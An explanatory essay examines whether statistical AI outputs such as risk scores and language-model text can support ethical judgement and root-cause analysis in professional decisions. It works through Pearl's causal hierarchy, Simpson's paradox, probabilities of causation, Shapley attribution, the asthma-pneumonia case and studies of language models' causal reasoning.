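# Can Statistical AI Outputs Support Ethical Judgement and Root-Cause Analysis in Professional Decisions?

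## The claim and its terms

Hospitals, courts, engineering firms and safety departments use software trained on data for tasks such as estimating how likely a patient is to return to the ward, sorting job applications and drafting incident reports. A *statistical output* is any score, label, probability or text that such software computes with a function whose parameters were fitted to data.

People who work with statistical AI outputs often hear the warning that these are only projections from past data, with no ethical reasoning or grasp of causes behind them, so a human has to supply both. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have disputed every part of this warning, including the claim that the outputs are only projections.

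### Who makes the claim

Truscott (2025) makes a version of this claim about health care in *When AI Sees, Yet Cannot Judge*. He grants that AI detects patterns and reduces technical errors such as missed diagnoses, but denies that it can weigh harm that is "ethical, relational, or situational". He argues that much of what a clinician notices, such as a silence or a glance, is never recorded in the data, and that when something goes wrong, a person has to explain the choice and take responsibility for it.

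Psycho-legal work is a clearer case because the question is explicitly about a cause. In South Africa, industrial psychologists write expert opinions on how an injury has affected someone's capacity to earn. One of them, Natasha Gerber, argues in Bizcommunity's *Why AI can't substitute human judgment in psycho-legal work* that AI can help with peripheral tasks but the psychologist should form the opinion. To work out how the incident changed this person's ability to earn, the psychologist has to compare the claimant's career with the one they would have had without the accident, which nobody has observed. Gerber doubts that any AI platform can replicate the judgement this takes.

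In *The limits of AI*, Bhardwaj makes the claim about business and public services generally. He argues that AI relies on patterns in its training data and cannot truly reason through causal links or feel the impetus to ask "why?". His example is a hiring tool that learns from a male-dominated company's old résumés that being male is a qualification. An essay in MIT Sloan Management Review states the moral concern most generally, warning that people may come to accept as right only what a calculation returns as correct.

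### The argument in premises

None of these writers lays the reasoning out step by step. Reconstructed, it looks like this:

1. Every output of an AI system is the value of a function that a training procedure has fitted to data.
2. Ethical judgement requires responsiveness to reasons: whoever judges must reach the verdict because of the considerations that count morally.
3. Root-cause analysis requires causal knowledge: whoever investigates must know what would have happened had some condition been different.
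4. No function fitted to data supplies responsiveness to reasons or causal knowledge.
5. So wherever a professional decision needs ethical judgement or root-cause analysis, a human must supply it.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a sedative. In a *root-cause analysis*, investigators look for the conditions that produced the error and the changes that would prevent another one. Perhaps two vials had nearly identical labels, or the pump accepted any number the nurse typed. *Ethical judgement* means deciding what ought to be done by identifying and weighing the moral reasons in a case. Here, that includes deciding what the hospital owes the family and whether the nurse deserves punishment. Both inform *professional decisions*, which are made by someone who owes a duty of care, must give reasons and has to answer for the result.

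The last of those definitions is partly about the standing of whoever gives the opinion. In the Bizcommunity article, Gerber cites *Ndebele v Minister of Police*, a 2022 case in which a South African court rejected the evidence of a self-described earnings expert. Her report resembled an industrial psychologist's, but she had neither the registration nor the rigorous method. The rejected expert was human, so some of what Gerber requires of an opinion concerns who may give it and who answers for it, rather than what a computer can or can't work out.

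Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premises 2 and 3 describe human practices, though philosophers disagree about how much ethical judgement requires beyond a correct verdict. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The step from premise 4 to the conclusion also assumes that the human in question has what the function lacks, and uses it. People usually defend premise 4 by pointing out that the outputs are "purely statistical". Knowing how the outputs are produced helps clarify what that phrase covers.

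### How a score and a sentence come about

Take a score for the chance that a discharged patient returns to hospital within thirty days. Its designers choose some inputs, say age and the number of admissions in the past year, and a formula that turns them into a number between 0 and 1. A common choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × admissions

The b's are the parameters. A fitting procedure starts from arbitrary values, computes p for thousands of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, and adjusts the b's so that p rises for those who came back and falls for those who didn't. It stops when further adjustments no longer improve the match between p and the outcomes. Suppose it stops at b₀ = −4, b₁ = 0.03 and b₂ = 0.8 (invented figures). A 70-year-old with one earlier admission gets z = −4 + 2.1 + 0.8 = −1.1, so p is about 0.25. If the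 score is well calibrated, about a quarter of the patients who receive 0.25 will return. The procedure receives no explanation of why patients return, and the formula has no way to represent one.

A *language model* has far more parameters, and it predicts text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a system trained to predict how likely a token is, given the text around it. A token is a word, a character or some other short string. Training takes a passage, computes a probability for each possible next token, and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

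In this example of one generation step, the text so far reads "The infusion pump stopped because of a", and only three words can follow, to keep the arithmetic simple. The model computes a raw score for each word. The program then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, 11.107.

| Candidate cause | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| blockage | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
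| leak | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| fault | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The program draws one word with these odds, or simply takes the likeliest, adds it to the text and starts again.

The 0.665 is the probability that the word "blockage" comes next in this text, not the probability that a blockage stopped the pump. Many systems divide the raw scores by a routine setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.7, the same scores become 0.771, 0.185 and 0.044, even though nothing about the pump has changed.

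Most users never use a model in this state, because developers train it further. In one kind of later training, people compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. In another, the model makes many attempts at a task with a checkable result, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable. The arithmetic of a single step stays the same, but a high score, which used to mean roughly that a writer would continue this way, now reflects what has earned approval or passed the test.

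Tools give a model information from outside. A surrounding program detects text in the form of a command, runs the command and adds the result to the text from which the model computes its next token. The answer can then depend on a calculation or a database entry that no training document contained. Even without tools, a model that writes out intermediate steps has more information to use at the end than at the start. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) bases its case on the claim that such models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own utterances.

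### Four meanings of "purely statistical"

The phrase can mean at least four things.

- *Fitted to data*: a fitting procedure set the parameters.
- *Trained only to predict*: the procedure rewarded nothing except a match with recorded outcomes or recorded text.
- *Using only associations*: the output depends on which things occur together in the data, and nothing in the function stands for how one thing brings about another.
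- *Reporting a probability*: the output states how likely something is.

| System | Fitted to data | Trained only to predict | Using only associations | Reporting a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission score | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model trained on text prediction alone | yes | yes | disputed | for the next token; the finished text may state none |
| Language model with later training | yes | no | disputed | as above |
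| The same model with tools | yes, though the tool results are not | no | disputed | as above |

Only the readmission score is purely statistical in every sense. Outside AI, too, something can be statistical in one sense but not in another. A surgeon who quotes a one-in-fifty risk of stroke reports a probability. An estimate of a drug's effect from a randomised trial is fitted to data, but it describes what happens when doctors intervene, which ordinary patient records alone do not establish.

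The disputed column matters most for premise 4. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts that language models are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, but denies that this limits them to facts about strings. Early models that counted short word sequences were limited in this way, but a probabilistic model can also have hierarchical structure. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review some evidence from inside the models. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. Freire, Nahon and colleagues also caution that information decoded from a model may play no robust part in its behaviour.

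There is also evidence from behaviour. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in ordinary prose, without sample sentences. The languages' rules conflicted with common patterns of text, so a system that followed only those patterns should have made mistakes. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied a good deal between models. The preprint claims an existence proof of some abstraction from meaning, which is well short of human-equivalent understanding. Its tasks did not involve finding causes.

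In premise 1, "statistical" need only mean "fitted to data", but at least the causal half of premise 4 requires a meaning closer to "using only associations". Showing that a system is fitted to data does not show that it uses only associations, and using the same word for both meanings makes this gap easy to miss.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known source of the claim that a language model "only predicts" is the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. They argue that a language pairs form, the strings of letters or sounds, with meaning, which is what a speaker wants to convey. In their view, the training data contain only form, so a system that learns from them has no access to meaning, however fluent it becomes. The system combines forms by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to finding a person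 with intentions behind the words.

Bender later explained the term "stochastic parrot" in an interview (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*). She said the paper drew on the image of the bird, but that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, which is why the output is not a verbatim copy. She also recalled that in late 2020 most language models still worked as components of larger systems, for instance by re-ranking candidate transcripts in speech recognition. Bender has since presented the argument to a medical audience, with criteria for when synthetic text is appropriate in medicine.

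Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller use a thought experiment, retold by Freire and colleagues, to illustrate the limit they have in mind. A hyper-intelligent octopus observes the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict the replies and eventually impersonates one of them. The chat goes well until a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus can't observe. Freire and colleagues add that the argument assumes a theory of meaning in which words get their meaning from their relation to the world and to speakers' intentions. If a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, as distributional semantics holds, then text carries a good deal of meaning.

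Bender and colleagues also worried that synthetic text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for it. Truscott's remark that models cannot testify relates to this worry. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven claims associated with the parrot label that differ in what could refute them. Evidence of internal representations counts against the claim that a language model is merely a table of word-to-word frequencies, but not against the claim that a model cannot answer for what it produces, since that claim concerns a social role. A commenter on the essay defends "solely predicting" as an accurate description of models before later training, but concedes that it no longer fits them afterward.

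A result from September 2026 shows how little the description now tells us about ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 mathematical problems, all unsolved as of August, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom had chosen for their significance and difficulty. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one with a counterexample and the other with a proof, and the other four models solved none. The solutions cannot have come from the training data, because none existed when that data ended, but the model could use a command line, Python, an algebra system and an offline archive of 476,000 papers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

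Two out of 68 is a low rate, and Epoch AI calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". But nobody could have predicted even that rate just from knowing that the system emits one probable token after another. The result doesn't settle premise 4, because Lean can check a proof automatically, and the proof doesn't require judging what caused an overdose or what the hospital owes the family.

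### Supporting a decision and making it

An output *supports* a decision when a person treats it as one consideration among others, can go against it and is responsible for the choice. It *makes* the decision, and so replaces the person, when it determines what happens without anyone weighing the individual case. A discharge nurse who sees a readmission score of 0.25, reads the notes and decides to phone the patient has used the score as support. If the software instead books calls for everyone above 0.2 and skips the rest, it has made the decision about each patient, although whoever chose the 0.2 threshold made a decision about all of them. Truscott says much the same about delegation in general, arguing that the ethical complexity moves to those who permitted it. Some arrangements are hard to classify, such as when a doctor is formally the decision-maker but signs two hundred recommendations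 a day without opening a record.

Truscott, Gerber and Bhardwaj all leave AI some supporting role, so they object mainly to AI replacing people. The argument's conclusion, that a human must supply ethical judgement and causal analysis, does not distinguish between supporting people and replacing them. It might mean that an output cannot help a person think about causes or duties, or that it cannot take that person's place. Doctors rely on thermometers every day, although a thermometer has no causal knowledge or ethics. Conversely, the law might bar a system with excellent causal knowledge from making a decision, so that a person is answerable for the result.

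## Why a pattern in data does not identify a cause

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether double-checking prevents medication errors. In a double-check, a second nurse verifies the dose before the first nurse gives it. The hospital has records of 2,000 doses, half of high-risk drugs such as opioids and half of low-risk drugs. The figures are invented.

| Doses | Checked | Errors | Not checked | Errors |
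|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Low-risk | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

Within each risk group, checked doses went wrong half as often as unchecked ones. Overall, they went wrong more often, because nurses mostly check high-risk drugs, which make up 80% of checked doses but only 20% of unchecked ones. A manager who reads only the bottom row might therefore abolish the check. Statisticians call such a reversal between groups and totals Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen et al., 2025) illustrates it with a treatment that seems to help patients overall, although it harms both the younger and the older ones.

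The finer breakdown is not always the right one, and deciding when to use it takes knowledge that the table doesn't contain.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

- *Association* is about what to expect on seeing something. P(error | check) is the share of errors among the doses that nurses happened to check, which is 4.2%.
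- *Intervention* is about what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. P(error | do(check)) is the share of errors the hospital would see if it required a check on every dose.
- A *counterfactual* is about what would have happened in a case that turned out otherwise. A nurse gave this dose without a check, and it went wrong. Would it have gone wrong with one?

A *structural causal model* makes the differences exact. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and from background conditions, and it assigns probabilities to those conditions. For the hospital, the equations might be:

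risk = f₁(u₁)

check = f₂(risk, u₂)

error = f₃(risk, check, u₃)

The u's stand for everything the model leaves out, such as how tired the nurse is. Running the equations unchanged gives the observational probabilities. For an intervention, the analyst deletes the equation for "check", sets "check" to "yes" for every dose and runs the rest, so the drug's risk no longer affects which doses get checked. For a counterfactual, the analyst keeps only the values of the u's that fit what actually happened to the dose, then changes "check" and reruns the model with those values.

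The three answers can differ widely. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) constructs a population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. If everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody were. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so the patients who take it are mostly the ones it helps. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died, so the doctors chose well.

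The readmission score from the previous section measures association, since its formula was fitted to what happened to past patients under ordinary care. Other trained systems are fitted to data that come from interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues match supervised learning with association, and reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the results, with intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits, programs that repeatedly choose among options and record the reward, as its example of the intervention level.

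### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the answers at a lower level almost never determine the answers at a higher one. Two causal models can give all the same observational probabilities but different effects for an intervention. They can also give the same result for every possible experiment but different answers to a counterfactual question. The levels *collapse* for a given model if every other model that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero among all models. Roughly, a causal model drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have probability 0 of being one of these.

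One explanation of the hospital's records is that checking halves the risk of an error. Another is that checking has no effect on errors, which depend instead on how busy the shift is. Under this second explanation, high-risk doses go wrong 4% of the time on quiet shifts and 12% on busy ones, with or without a check, and nurses tend to skip the check when they are busy.

| High-risk doses | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | Total |
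|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 28 errors in 700 | 12 errors in 100 | 40 errors in 800 |
| Not checked | 2 errors in 50 | 18 errors in 150 | 20 errors in 200 |

The totals match the records exactly. The low-risk doses also fit if their error rate is 1% on quiet shifts and 5% on busy ones, all 200 checked doses were given on quiet shifts, and 200 of the 800 unchecked doses were given on busy ones. If the hospital never recorded how busy its shifts were, a million more records of the same kind would not help it tell which explanation is correct. Yet requiring a check on every dose would prevent many errors if the first explanation is correct and none if the second is.

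The general proof uses the same method. For any model in which variables depend on one another, Bareinboim and colleagues build a second model that produces identical observational data, but in which a common background cause accounts for all of the dependence. They conclude that observational data alone never determine all the effects of interventions. Experimental data, however, can sometimes determine counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a fully deterministic model as a simple example.

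Outside such cases, even a perfect experiment does not settle counterfactual questions. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a randomised trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to survival. A patient took the treatment and died. In one model that fits the trial, the treatment affects nobody, so this patient would have died anyway. In another model that fits equally well, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, so this patient would have lived without it. The trial results are therefore not enough to decide whether the treatment is to blame for the death.

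The theorem limits what can be concluded from a body of data, whether a person or a computer analyses it. Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more computing power nor more data from the same level would help. A consultant who has only the hospital's table faces the same limit as software fitted to it. A head nurse who knows that checks lapse on busy shifts is better placed, because she knows something about the hospital that is not in the table. Someone could also write that knowledge into a model.

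The theorem applies to inference without causal assumptions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes it as showing that causal inference is impossible without additional assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an older slogan, "no causes-in, no causes-out", and use the second half of their chapter to discuss what can be inferred once some causal assumptions are made.

### From records to the effect of checking

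Suppose the hospital is willing to assume that the risk of the drug is the only thing that influences both whether a nurse gets a dose checked and whether it goes wrong. The risk level is then a *confounder*, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and the analyst can remove its influence with a formula that *back-door adjustment* uses:

P(error | do(check)) = Σ_z P(error | check, z) × P(z)

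Here z runs over the two risk levels. Half of all doses are high-risk, so each level gets a weight of 0.5:

- with a check: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.03
- without a check: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.06

So checking every dose would produce an error rate of 3.0%, and checking none would produce 6.0%. The raw rate of 4.2% averages the same 5% and 1%, but weights them by the shares of high-risk and low-risk drugs among the checked doses (0.8 and 0.2). The formula weights them by the shares among all doses.

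The adjustment formula follows from the causal model. The probability of any combination of risk, check and error is the product of three factors: P(risk), P(check | risk) and P(error | check, risk). The middle factor describes the nurses' choices about which doses to check. A rule that every dose needs a check overrides those choices but does not change the other two factors. Deleting the middle factor and summing over the risk levels therefore gives the formula. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) uses the same expression for the effect on headaches of giving all patients aspirin.

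A back-door path is a path in the causal diagram that starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Here, it runs from the check back to the risk level, then to the error. Adjustment is valid if the chosen variables block every such path and none of them is an effect of the supposed cause. Each risk group must also contain both checked and unchecked doses to allow a comparison. If busy shifts are the real explanation, a back-door path through the workload stays open, and the 3.0% and 6.0% figures are wrong. The true rate would then be 3.9% with or without checks.

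Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. Suppose staff file an incident report when a check turns up a discrepancy and also when a patient receives a wrong dose. Among doses with a report, those without a check will nearly all be errors, because hardly anything else would have led to a report. If an analyst studies only reported incidents, checking will look protective even if it does nothing. The report is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. A table can contain the same numbers whether a variable is a confounder or a collider, but Du and colleagues note that in Simpson's paradox the breakdown by subgroup is the right one only if the variable behind it is a confounder.

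Bareinboim and colleagues show that if an analyst has measured every relevant factor and drawn the diagram correctly, observational data are enough to determine the effect of any intervention. They add that this condition fails in most real situations. When some confounders are hidden, Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of rules, can show whether the diagram and the data still determine the effect. Sometimes they do not, and the hospital then needs stronger assumptions or an experiment.

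In a randomised trial, a coin toss would decide which doses get a check. High-risk drugs and busy shifts would then be about equally common in both groups, whether or not anyone had recorded them. With 1,000 doses in each group, if checking halves the risk, the hospital could expect about 30 errors with checks and 60 without. If workload explains the whole pattern in the records, it could expect about 39 errors in each group. The trial could therefore separate two explanations that the records could not. Its results would still depend on assumptions, for example that nurses follow the coin toss and that next year's staff and drugs will resemble this year's.

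### From the general effect to a single error

Root-cause analysis starts from an event that has already happened. Suppose a nurse gave a high-risk dose without a check, and the dose was wrong. Checks halve errors in general, but that doesn't establish that the missing check caused this error, since 5% of high-risk doses are wrong even with a check.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a quantity for this. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did in fact occur:

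PN = P(Y_x′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

X is the supposed cause, the missing check, and Y is the error. Y_x′ is the value Y would have had if X had been false, that is, if the nurse had obtained a check. The question is counterfactual, like the one the industrial psychologists in the previous section face when they estimate what a claimant would have earned without the accident.

If there is no confounding within the high-risk group, the records imply that ten of every 100 high-risk doses would go wrong without a check and five would go wrong with one. If checking also never causes an error, the five that go wrong with a check would go wrong without one too. A check would therefore have prevented the other five of the ten errors made without one, so the probability of necessity is 5/10, or 0.5.

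But checks can cause errors. The second nurse might interrupt the first at the wrong moment, or "correct" a dose that was right. Suppose h of the five doses that go wrong with a check do so only because of the check. Then the other 5 − h would go wrong either way, so a check would have prevented 5 + h of the ten unchecked errors. The probability of necessity is therefore (5 + h)/10, which lies between 0.5 and 1 because h can be anything from 0 to 5. At the upper end, a check would have prevented all ten unchecked errors but caused five others.

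Tian and Pearl's general bounds give the same result. Without confounding,

max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)] / P(y | x)

where y′ means that no error occurs. With P(y | x) = 0.10 and P(y | x′) = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.10/0.10 = 1. The assumption that checking never causes errors is an instance of *monotonicity*, under which PN equals the lower bound. That bound can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 0.10/0.05 = 2. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, so no cleverer calculation can narrow them without further assumptions. A larger trial would measure the 5% and the 10% more precisely, but the interval would still run from about 0.5 to 1.

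According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before they hold someone responsible, because the probability of necessity (PN) must then exceed 0.5, which satisfies the standard of "more probable than not". The missing check has a relative risk of exactly 2, so it would just fail this test. Tian and Pearl call the practice conservative, since PN can exceed 0.5 even when the relative risk is lower. Their argument assumes no confounding. If busy shifts explain the hospital's records and checking does nothing, then no missing check caused an error, and PN is 0 even though the relative risk is still 2.

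This definition assumes there is a definite fact about whether each dose would have gone wrong with a check. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) drops that assumption and works with chances, so the same dose under the same conditions might or might not go wrong. Monotonicity then means that the supposed cause never lowers the chance of the effect.

Tian and Pearl also define a *probability of sufficiency*, which here is the probability that leaving out the check would have caused an error in a dose that was checked and went well. Assuming monotonicity and no confounding again, it is (0.10 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.05. So a missing check has an even chance of having been necessary for an error, but is rarely enough to cause one. Something else usually has to go wrong too, such as two vials having nearly identical labels, and an investigation that stops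 at the missing check will overlook it.

### Attributing an anomaly to its sources

When several conditions contribute to an event, their probabilities of necessity don't show how much each one contributed. If an error required both a missing check and a confusing label, each was necessary, and the two probabilities can add up to more than 1. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) remarks that current formal theories of causation offer no obvious definition of a "root cause", and proposes a way to attribute an anomaly to the variables upstream of it. Budhathoki and colleagues (2022) developed this into a method that uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors.

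The method starts from a causal diagram, with an equation relating each variable to its direct causes and its own noise term. The analyst can substitute these equations into one another to express the final outcome in terms of the noise terms alone. A variable counts as a source of the anomaly to the extent that its own noise term was unusual, not just because its causes gave it an unusual value.

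Suppose the hospital has so many errors one night that it would expect only one night in 64 to be as bad. Two things are unusual that night, a staffing gap and a surge of high-risk admissions. The analyst uses the causal model to fix one or both at that night's value, let everything else vary as usual, and compute how likely such a bad night becomes.

| Fixed at that night's value | Chance of a night this bad | Doublings above 1/64 |
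|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/64 | 0 |
| Staffing gap | 1/16 | 2 |
| Surge in admissions | 1/32 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

The staffing gap's contribution depends on whether the analyst adds it before or after the surge. It adds 2 doublings if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, raising the total from 1 to 6. Its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The surge adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages 2.5, so the two shares sum to the full 6. The rule splits the joint effect evenly between the two conditions by convention, not because of evidence about the hospital. The shares also don't show which condition would be cheaper or fairer to change.

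All of this depends on the diagram, which the 2019 paper assumes the analyst already has and which must describe the anomalous period as well as normal operation. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the method of Budhathoki and colleagues also assumes that the anomaly does not originate in the connections between variables. This assumption excludes some familiar failures from the method. For example, if the second nurse has begun to sign without looking, the number of checks is normal, but a check no longer has its usual effect. The 2023 paper therefore attributes anomalies to connections as well as variables.

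Often nobody has the full causal diagram. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* treats a failure as an unintended intervention that changes how one or more variables respond to their causes. The analyst compares data from before and after the failure and looks for a variable whose behaviour has changed even after allowing for its direct causes. If the diagram is fully known and there is a single root cause, a few comparisons are enough to find it. If a variable has changed, the root cause is either that variable or something upstream of it, and if it behaves as before, everything upstream can be ruled out. In a straight chain of 1,000 components, testing the middle of the remaining stretch each time would find the root cause in about ten tests.

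When only part of the diagram is known, a failure can help to complete it. Suppose normal records show that staffing is linked to checking and checking to errors, and that staffing and errors are independent once the analyst takes checking into account. The analyst cannot tell from these records which way the influences run. Then a failure occurs in which checking drops and errors rise, while staffing stays the same. If checking influenced staffing, staffing should have changed too, so the influence must run from staffing to checking. Errors cannot also influence checking, because two separate causes of checking would have left a different pattern in the normal records. So checking influences errors, and the root cause lies in checking. The paper proves that such reasoning can find root causes, even when there are several, using a number of tests that grows only in proportion to the number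 of variables. The proof assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that no two influences cancel out exactly.

Engineers can automate much of this procedure. *ORCA* (Nguyen Xuan, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2026) presents software agents that guide experts in fields such as manufacturing and medicine from discovering a causal diagram to analysing root causes.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, a well-known case in which a real system learned a true pattern but would have given dangerous advice. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher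 risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

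Sending asthma patients home because a model rated them low-risk would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. The model had learned P(death | asthma) under the care that hospitals were then giving. The decision required P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), and the records contained little about that because hospitals rarely treated such patients at home. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospitals could not expose the problem, since those patients had received the same care. The researchers could not easily run an experiment either because, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to get less biased data.

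The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have had a low death rate because of aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the original study had not noticed. An expert can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. But without the asthma term, the model would still predict no higher risk for asthma patients than for others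 with the same symptoms. Redrawing the curve requires an estimate of how dangerous asthma is without intensive care, and that estimate has to come from outside the data. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading even a transparent model as causal, because its curves can change when someone adds or removes a variable.

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. An insurer who wants to predict deaths under existing care needs only an association, and asthma patients really are at lower risk under that care. The model is wrong for a doctor deciding whom to admit, because the doctor needs to know how an intervention, in this case admission, would change a patient's risk.

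The doctors' contribution in this case partly supports the fourth premise of the previous section's argument, that no function fitted to data supplies causal knowledge. The premise is true of functions fitted to observational records without causal assumptions, but not of functions fitted to trial results or to records combined with a correct causal model. A computer can calculate the 3.0% and 6.0% in the double-check example with simple arithmetic once someone has established that the drug's risk is the only confounder. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the field as relying on such assumptions.

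In the pneumonia project, the assumptions came from doctors who knew how hospitals treated people with asthma. In other cases, they might come from an experiment or an engineer's wiring diagram. Written accounts of how things work are another possible source, and language models are trained on many of them. The hierarchy theorem requires only that causal knowledge come from something other than the observational data, whoever or whatever supplies it.

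## What language models do with causal questions

People who write that look-alike labels cause dosing errors usually have some evidence, such as a hospital's error counts before and after it changed its labels. A language model trained on many such sentences may answer questions about labels correctly without having processed any dosing records. In 2023, computer scientists disagreed about whether this amounts to causal knowledge.

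### The causal parrots dispute

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models cannot be causal and try to explain why they sometimes seem to be. Their explanation uses a *meta-SCM*, a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other structural causal models. In a model of the hospital, the variables are labels and errors. In the meta-SCM, one variable is the fact that labels affect errors, and this fact influences what people write. Text therefore contains correlations between causal facts, which a system can learn by ordinary prediction. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gets a causal inference right, such correlations were present in its training text. If so, the model only recites causal knowledge, and their experiments suggested that the models of the time did even this poorly.

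The opposing view is that text records the results of experiments, so a system can learn from it what interventions do without carrying any out. Its best-known advocates are Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. According to Du and colleagues' summary of that work, language models could infer causal relationships from variable names alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods. Anyone who has read some geography can tell from the names that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, but often couldn't tell this from two unlabelled columns of numbers.

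The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both trace the causal content to people who found something out and wrote it down. The causal hierarchy theorem allows for this, because a report of what happened when a hospital changed its labels describes the result of an intervention, not just observational data about labels. An investigator who looks up the same report also relies on other people's findings, which doesn't make them less useful. How a model copes when no text contains the answer matters more for root-cause analysis. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, judged that models could already answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like several domain experts combined, but could not yet discover new knowledge or support high-stakes decisions precisely enough.

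Later experiments let us assess separately how well models recall known causes, reason from a causal structure given in the prompt, and discover causes from data.

### Recalling known causes

A model that mostly recalls causal facts should do worse on events that happened after its training data ended. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built a set of causal questions, CausalProbe-2024, from texts that the tested models had almost certainly not seen. The models did significantly worse on it than on earlier benchmarks. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge stored in their parameters and lack human-like causal reasoning. The drop fits that conclusion, but the new questions may also have been harder in other ways, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

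Recall can also override the evidence. Du and colleagues tested three models that are now out of date. They gave each one simulated data about a drink and people's health, and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, so its answers did not depend on the data either. The error here came from inferring causes from names, which looked like a strength in the work of Kıcıman and colleagues.

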